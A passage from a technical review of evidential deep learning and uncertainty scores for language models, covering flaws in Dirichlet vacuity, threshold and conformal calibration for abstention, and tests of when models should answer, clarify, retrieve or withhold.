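Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, confirm the central result with a different argument. They prove that a common form of evidential training is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model where every example has its own probability vector. Each vector has only one observed label, which counts as ν observations. More data adds vectors without adding observations of any existing vector, so vacuity stays at K / (K + ν).

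Their repair replaces ν with an estimate of how much training data lies near the input:

alpha_k = 1 + n × d(x) × p_k

where n is the number of training examples and d(x) is their estimated density at input x. If this amounts to about 50 nearby examples and the class probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the evidence is 40 and 10. Ten times as much data would give 400 and 100. Far from the training data, the evidence approaches zero.

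Calculating evidence from a density estimate gives it the meaning that the coin-tossing analogy suggests, provided the estimate is good. Shen and colleagues found that earlier density-based methods could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions, and a language model's hidden state has thousands. The scale of the evidence is also partly arbitrary, because density depends on the units of the features. Doubling the values of ten features divides the density, and hence the evidence, by 1,024.

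*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have questioned evidential uncertainty and reports that a more expressive formulation with a different loss reduces the problems in practice. Better test results would make such a method more useful, but wouldn't refute the theorem about the standard losses.

### Davies's evidence that total strength tracks the class

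Davies and colleagues found a different problem in 2023. They fine-tuned BERT, a small text encoder, with an evidential loss, then trained simple classifiers to predict each text's class from its total strength alone. If strength measured only familiarity, it should be a poor predictor of class. The table shows the accuracy of the best of these classifiers.

| Dataset | Classes | From total strength alone | From the full model |
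|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Blog authors' gender | 2 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Newsgroup topics | 20 | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| MNIST digits (image network) | 10 | 37.9% | 98.1% |

On the film reviews, each class had collapsed to almost a single strength, so the number mostly repeated the prediction.

Davies and colleagues suspect the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, because a network that often confuses a class with others can lower its loss by producing less evidence for inputs of that kind. In 90 networks trained on MNIST, the correlation between the share of a digit's images that the network recognised and its uncertainty about that digit was −0.998. The correlation was −0.49 and −0.40 for two methods that also train on unfamiliar examples. For one of these, Prior Networks, strength predicted the class of film reviews only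 55% of the time, close to guessing.

High accuracy in this test shows that the classes have different strengths, but the difference may be tiny. Strengths of 20.0 and 20.1 would identify two classes perfectly but hardly affect the detection of an input with a strength of 5. With a larger difference, such as a vacuity of 0.10 for positive reviews and 0.17 for negative ones, a threshold of 0.15 would flag every negative review as unfamiliar. Separate thresholds for each predicted class would avoid this.

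Pandey and colleagues defend part of this behaviour, describing high vacuity near the boundary between classes as an intentional design choice that helps prevent overconfident errors. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to catch likely mistakes. But a boundary case can be ambiguous even with plenty of training data, so its high vacuity is not a sign of missing knowledge. Pandey and colleagues study how evidential networks learn and treat the meaning of their uncertainty as a separate question.

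### A checklist for reading or running a test

1. **Count the options.** Check the number of answer options in every question, report K for both datasets and use the same K for both. Treat results with different K as uninterpretable.
2. **Run a null test.** Split the familiar test set in half at random and score one half with the settings for the unfamiliar set. The AUROC should be about 0.5. This test would have exposed the five-option error.
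3. **Check where the code reads the logits.** If it always reads the last position, pad shorter prompts on the left. Padding on the right can make it read the logits of a padding token.
4. **Describe the shift.** State whether the unfamiliar questions differ in subject, format, difficulty or several of these. Include both near and far examples.
5. **Report accuracy on each dataset.** Then repeat the comparison using only questions the model answered correctly, which partly separates unfamiliarity from difficulty.
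6. **Include simple baselines.** Compare vacuity with the maximum probability of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, the length of the question and the distance between internal representations.
7. **Compare within each predicted class.** For multiple-choice questions, shuffle the options and check that the result does not depend on the letter.
8. **Repeat the training.** Use several random seeds. If the results include AUPR, give the score that random guessing would reach.
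9. **Test the meaning of the evidence separately.** Train on 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and measure vacuity on the same held-out familiar questions. If accuracy rises but vacuity does not fall, do not describe vacuity as a measure of missing knowledge. Repeat with another value of λ or β to see how much of the score the developer has set by hand.

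## Turning a score into a decision to abstain

Even a score that ranks answers well needs a threshold before a system can use it to decide which answers to show. The system answers when the uncertainty is below the threshold and abstains otherwise. A developer sets the threshold using labelled questions, and it can fail when users ask different kinds of questions.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold affects both coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trade-off between them to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for a classifier that receives one penalty for errors and another for declining to answer.

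The usual procedure, which *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) follows, picks the most permissive threshold that meets a target error rate:

1. Set aside several hundred labelled questions that played no part in training the model or tuning the score.
2. Generate an answer to each and sort the answers from least to most uncertain.
3. Go down the list and, after each answer, calculate the coverage and the error rate so far. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve.
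4. Find the highest coverage at which the error rate meets the target, and use the uncertainty at that point as the threshold.
5. Check the result on a further set of labelled questions.

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The curves overlap less when the AUROC is higher. The table shows how many wrong answers remain as the system answers fewer questions.

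| Questions answered | Wrong answers, AUROC 0.6 | Wrong answers, AUROC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| 800 | 218 (27%) | 165 (21%) |
| 500 | 120 (24%) | 59 (12%) |
| 200 | 40 (20%) | 11 (5%) |

With a target error rate of 20%, the system can answer 781 questions using the better score and 187 using the weaker one. With a target of 10%, it can answer 425 questions using the better score and gets 43 of them wrong. The weaker score cannot reach 10% at any useful coverage.

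Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and two scores with the same AUROC can have different risk–coverage curves. The low-uncertainty end of the curve matters most for a strict target, because a few confident errors there can make the target unreachable. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer only 0.9% of ARC-Challenge questions at a 10% error rate when the score was average log-likelihood, but 46.3% when the model checked its own answers. To compare whole curves, researchers use the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

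A developer who can specify how bad a wrong answer is relative to a right one doesn't need a target error rate. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c and abstaining is worth 0, the system should answer when the probability of being right is above c / (1 + c). With c = 4, that is 0.8. This rule needs a calibrated probability. Vacuity and LogTokU's reliability aren't calibrated probabilities, so the developer has to use the labelled questions to find the value of each score at which the probability of being right crosses 0.8.

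### From a threshold to a guarantee

If the error rate on the labelled questions is exactly 10%, the true rate could easily be higher. Conformal methods leave a margin for this. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a version that uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the system answers n labelled questions and gets k wrong, the upper bound on its true error rate is

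the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. A threshold passes if its bound is no higher than the target.

In the worked example, 43 errors in 425 answers give an upper bound of 12.9% on the error rate with δ = 0.05, so that threshold fails a 10% target. A stricter threshold, with 19 errors in 280 answers, has a bound of 9.8% and passes. To meet the target, the system therefore answers about 145 fewer questions per 1,000. A calibration set with fewer than 29 answered questions can't guarantee the 10% target, because the bound stays above 10% even with no errors.

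Testing many thresholds on the same questions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) avoids this by choosing candidate thresholds on one half of the calibration data and testing them on the other, from the strictest to the most permissive. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed, or abstains on every question if none did.

Salem and colleagues instead test 100 thresholds and take the most permissive one that passes. They aimed for a 5% chance that the error rate would exceed the target, but on test questions it did so in 9–11% of trials. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Choosing among 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing probably also contributed, as did chance variation in the test questions.

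The guarantee assumes that calibration and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from one pool. It also applies only to the average error rate over that pool, so the rate on one topic can be far above the target.

Some conformal guarantees limit the chance of releasing a wrong answer across all questions, rather than the error rate among released answers, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out for conformal abstention. For example, a system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong has released a wrong answer to only 5% of the questions, but 25% of its released answers are wrong.

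Ordinary conformal prediction has a related problem. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. If a model answers only when the set has a single member, those answers may be right less than 90% of the time, as Schmaltz (2025) explains in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*. For example, if half the sets have one member and contain the right answer 80% of the time, and the larger sets always contain it, the overall figure is still 90%.

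### LogTokU's second label

Ma and colleagues ran the main test of using an evidential score to decide when a language model should withhold an answer. The model labels tweets from the SemEval benchmark, which has 11 emotions, and may add a second emotion to its most probable one only when epistemic uncertainty (EU) is low. A correct second label gains a point and a wrong one loses a point. The table gives normalised scores in percent.

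| Rule | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one label | 77.5 | 74.2 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 79.1 | 77.2 |
| Always two labels | 77.3 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 79.4 | 91.9 | 83.1 |
| Second label by entropy | 79.3 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 82.3 | 94.8 | 84.0 |
| Second label by EU | 85.9 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 83.9 | 97.6 | 89.1 |

On the smallest Llama 3 model, where EU's lead over entropy is narrowest, most of the gain over giving one label comes from always giving two labels.

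The paper does not mention using separate tweets to choose the threshold, and it highlights the best point on each method's curve. A very strict threshold amounts to always giving one label, and a very loose one to always giving two. A threshold picked with the test labels can therefore never do worse than the better of those two fixed rules. The results fit this pattern, with a single shortfall of 0.03 points for entropy on Llama 2 70B. The scores in the table may be higher than a threshold fixed in advance would achieve.

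The baselines may also be weaker than they could be. As the paper describes them, the entropy rule adds a label when entropy is high, while the maximum-probability rule adds one when the top probability is high, which is nearly the opposite condition. Because one point is at stake either way, the best policy is to add the second label when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The missing comparison with that label's own probability therefore matters.

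Ma and colleagues present the experiment as a case of dynamic decoding, in which the software samples more cautiously when EU is high, for example by lowering the temperature. They tested only the choice between one label and two. The model never declined to give a first label, so the experiment doesn't show whether EU is a good basis for refusing to answer.

### Other tests of withholding

A literature search in December 2026 found no other experiment in which Dirichlet evidence alone decided what a language model withheld. The closest is on image classifiers. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki rank predictions by the total variance of the Dirichlet,

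Σ_k m_k(1 − m_k) / (alpha_0 + 1)

where m_k is the mean probability of class k. This combines the spread of the probabilities with the amount of evidence: it is 0.095 for alpha = (2, 2, 2), 0.071 for (4, 1, 1) and 0.001 for (200, 200, 200). Dirichlets fitted to an ensemble of ordinary classifiers did as well as evidentially trained networks or better. The evidential results also varied considerably with the loss, the penalty and the function that turns logits into evidence, so a developer would have to choose a new threshold after changing any of them.

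Manchingal and colleagues, who give each answer a range of probabilities, tested abstention on a language model by replacing the passage that supported the answer. On CoQA, the model answered only 3.6–7.6% of the altered prompts under their rule. It still answered most of them under semantic entropy, because no threshold could lower coverage to the level used for the comparison, probably because many questions had tied scores. If all the samples agree on 60% of questions, those questions all have a semantic entropy of zero, and no threshold can select the safest 40%.

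### Two numbers and five possible actions

With a single threshold, a model can only answer or abstain. Separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could in principle support more kinds of response, as LogTokU's quadrants suggest.

| Action | When it would apply | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Both uncertainties low | LogTokU's combined score as a ranking of answers |
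| Offer several answers | Several well-supported options | EU alone, for the second label in SemEval |
| Ask for clarification | The answer depends on what the user meant | Sampled interpretations, with no Dirichlet |
| Retrieve documents | Little evidence for any answer | The model's stated confidence; only a proposal for LogTokU |
| Abstain | Little evidence, and retrieval doesn't help | No test found with Dirichlet evidence on a language model |

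People seem to want different responses to the two kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians how an AI prescribing system should refer a case to them. For aleatoric uncertainty, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% preferred the system to abstain. For epistemic uncertainty, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% preferred abstention.

The most complete test of choosing between actions is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, who worked with agents that handle retail and airline requests. Their system generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates a distribution over the agent's next action under each. It splits the uncertainty as Hou and colleagues' method does, with disagreement between interpretations as the aleatoric part, and then applies two thresholds in order:

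1. If the aleatoric score is above its threshold, ask the user.
2. Otherwise, if the epistemic score is above its threshold, check the facts with read-only tools.
3. Otherwise, act.

The order matters because the facts worth checking may depend on what the user wants. The system completed 28.17% of tasks on τ-bench, a benchmark of such requests. This was an improvement of 4.57% on the best earlier method, with 2.17 fewer steps per task. In 19,022 steps from the benchmark, the missing information was about the outside world 89.1% of the time, so an agent that could only question the user would usually be asking the wrong source.

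A Dirichlet over next tokens can't simply replace those sampled interpretations, because LogTokU's aleatoric score also rises when a clear question has several right answers or wordings. The model doesn't need to ask the user to clarify in either case.

Ma and colleagues suggest retrieving documents when EU is high but leave this to future work. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies Dirichlet entropy to documents the system has already retrieved, so it doesn't address when to retrieve. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested that decision using confidence the model states in words. Retrieving only for low-confidence questions gave an average F1 score of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. But the extra confidence query raised total token use by 28.2%, and low confidence predicted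 only modestly whether retrieval would help (AUROC 0.628). An evidential score would avoid the extra query, so one is worth testing here.

### Training a model to abstain

The alternative is to teach the model itself when to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to say it doesn't know the answer to training questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a default reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

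A model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested all three methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They then set thresholds on other scores, including semantic entropy and a hidden-state probe, to match each trained model's coverage. The table gives average error rates in percent.

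| Training method | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | Model trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A threshold on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL beat the threshold, but mostly because its training also improved the answers. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, almost the same as the 84.6% for semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model only for accuracy and added a probe afterwards. This combination had a slightly lower average error rate than TruthRL, but only because of its results on Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was marginally better on the other two models.

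Coverage is also easier to adjust with a threshold than with the training reward. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

The comparison did not include evidential scores, but it suggests that a developer using one should train for accuracy first and calibrate the score afterwards. Accuracy training often made log-probability, self-evaluation and semantic entropy worse at ranking Llama's answers, whereas the probe, which was refitted after training, degraded less. An evidential score read from the logits could degrade in the same way.

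### When the threshold stops working

Scores are hard to compare between models. Salem and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the chosen option as the score, and applied the same procedure with the same 10% target to three models on ARC-Challenge. Qwen3-4B answered 85% of questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% and Gemma 3 4B answered 29%. Raw logits are even harder to compare because their typical size differs between models.

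A threshold may need recalibrating when the prompt changes. With Qwen3-4B, a threshold set using the default prompt gave an error rate of 7.3%, but the same threshold gave 20.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. A more formal wording of the prompt did not require a new threshold.

In another test, the calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half the test questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials with Qwen and 32% with Llama. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level removed these violations. Guaranteeing the target for every group at once reduced Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48%.

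A threshold calibrated on one dataset can miss its target on another. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share on TriviaQA differed from it. When Llama 3 8B was scored by asking the model whether its answer was true, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points after calibration on TriviaQA and 25.5 after calibration on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. For semantic entropy, the gaps were 3.5 and 7.3 points. None of the 19 methods in the study was evidential. Salem and colleagues found that 50 labelled questions from the new dataset were enough for Llama to answer 28% of ARC-Challenge, and 500 were enough for 70%.

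Changing the sampling temperature does not change the LogTokU score at a given position, because LogTokU uses the logits before the temperature is applied. It does change which tokens the software samples, and therefore the error rate at a given threshold. Some software returns logits already divided by the temperature, and the score then changes too. At a temperature of 2, logits of 20 and 18 become 10 and 9, and EU rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Semantic entropy itself rises with the temperature.

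### Right answers that users never see

In the worked example with an AUROC of 0.8 and a 10% target, the system abstains on 575 questions, 317 of which it would have answered correctly. Any report of a lower error rate should therefore include the number of correct answers lost to abstention.

Mistakes in the calibration labels reduce coverage further. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9%. With 10% of labels flipped, even a fully correct set of answers appears to have a 10% error rate, so hardly any threshold can pass. An automatic grader that rejects correct answers would have a similar effect.

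Models that abstain in words can also do so for the wrong reason. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an option made models choose it even when they had what they needed to answer. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered 52.5–83.4% of the affected questions. A threshold applied outside the model avoids this problem because the prompt need not mention abstaining.

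### Long answers with one false claim

If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the whole answer has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. A system that withholds every answer with a doubtful claim would discard many true claims along with each false one. But averaging scores across claims can hide a doubtful claim, just as averaging across tokens can hide a doubtful token.

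It is better to split the answer into claims, score each claim and apply the threshold to each score. The target error rate must then also be set per claim, because a 2% error rate per claim still leaves an error in a third of these answers. Bakman and colleagues found that scores designed for short answers can be adapted to long ones but work less well on them.

The system can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it, for example by replacing an exact date of birth with the decade. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tests this approach. Thresholds chosen on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, gave error rates on another benchmark, FactScore, that were broadly in line with their targets. LogTokU's token scores could help locate the doubtful detail, but a developer would first have to check on labelled claims that low reliability indicates false details,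 not just unusual names.
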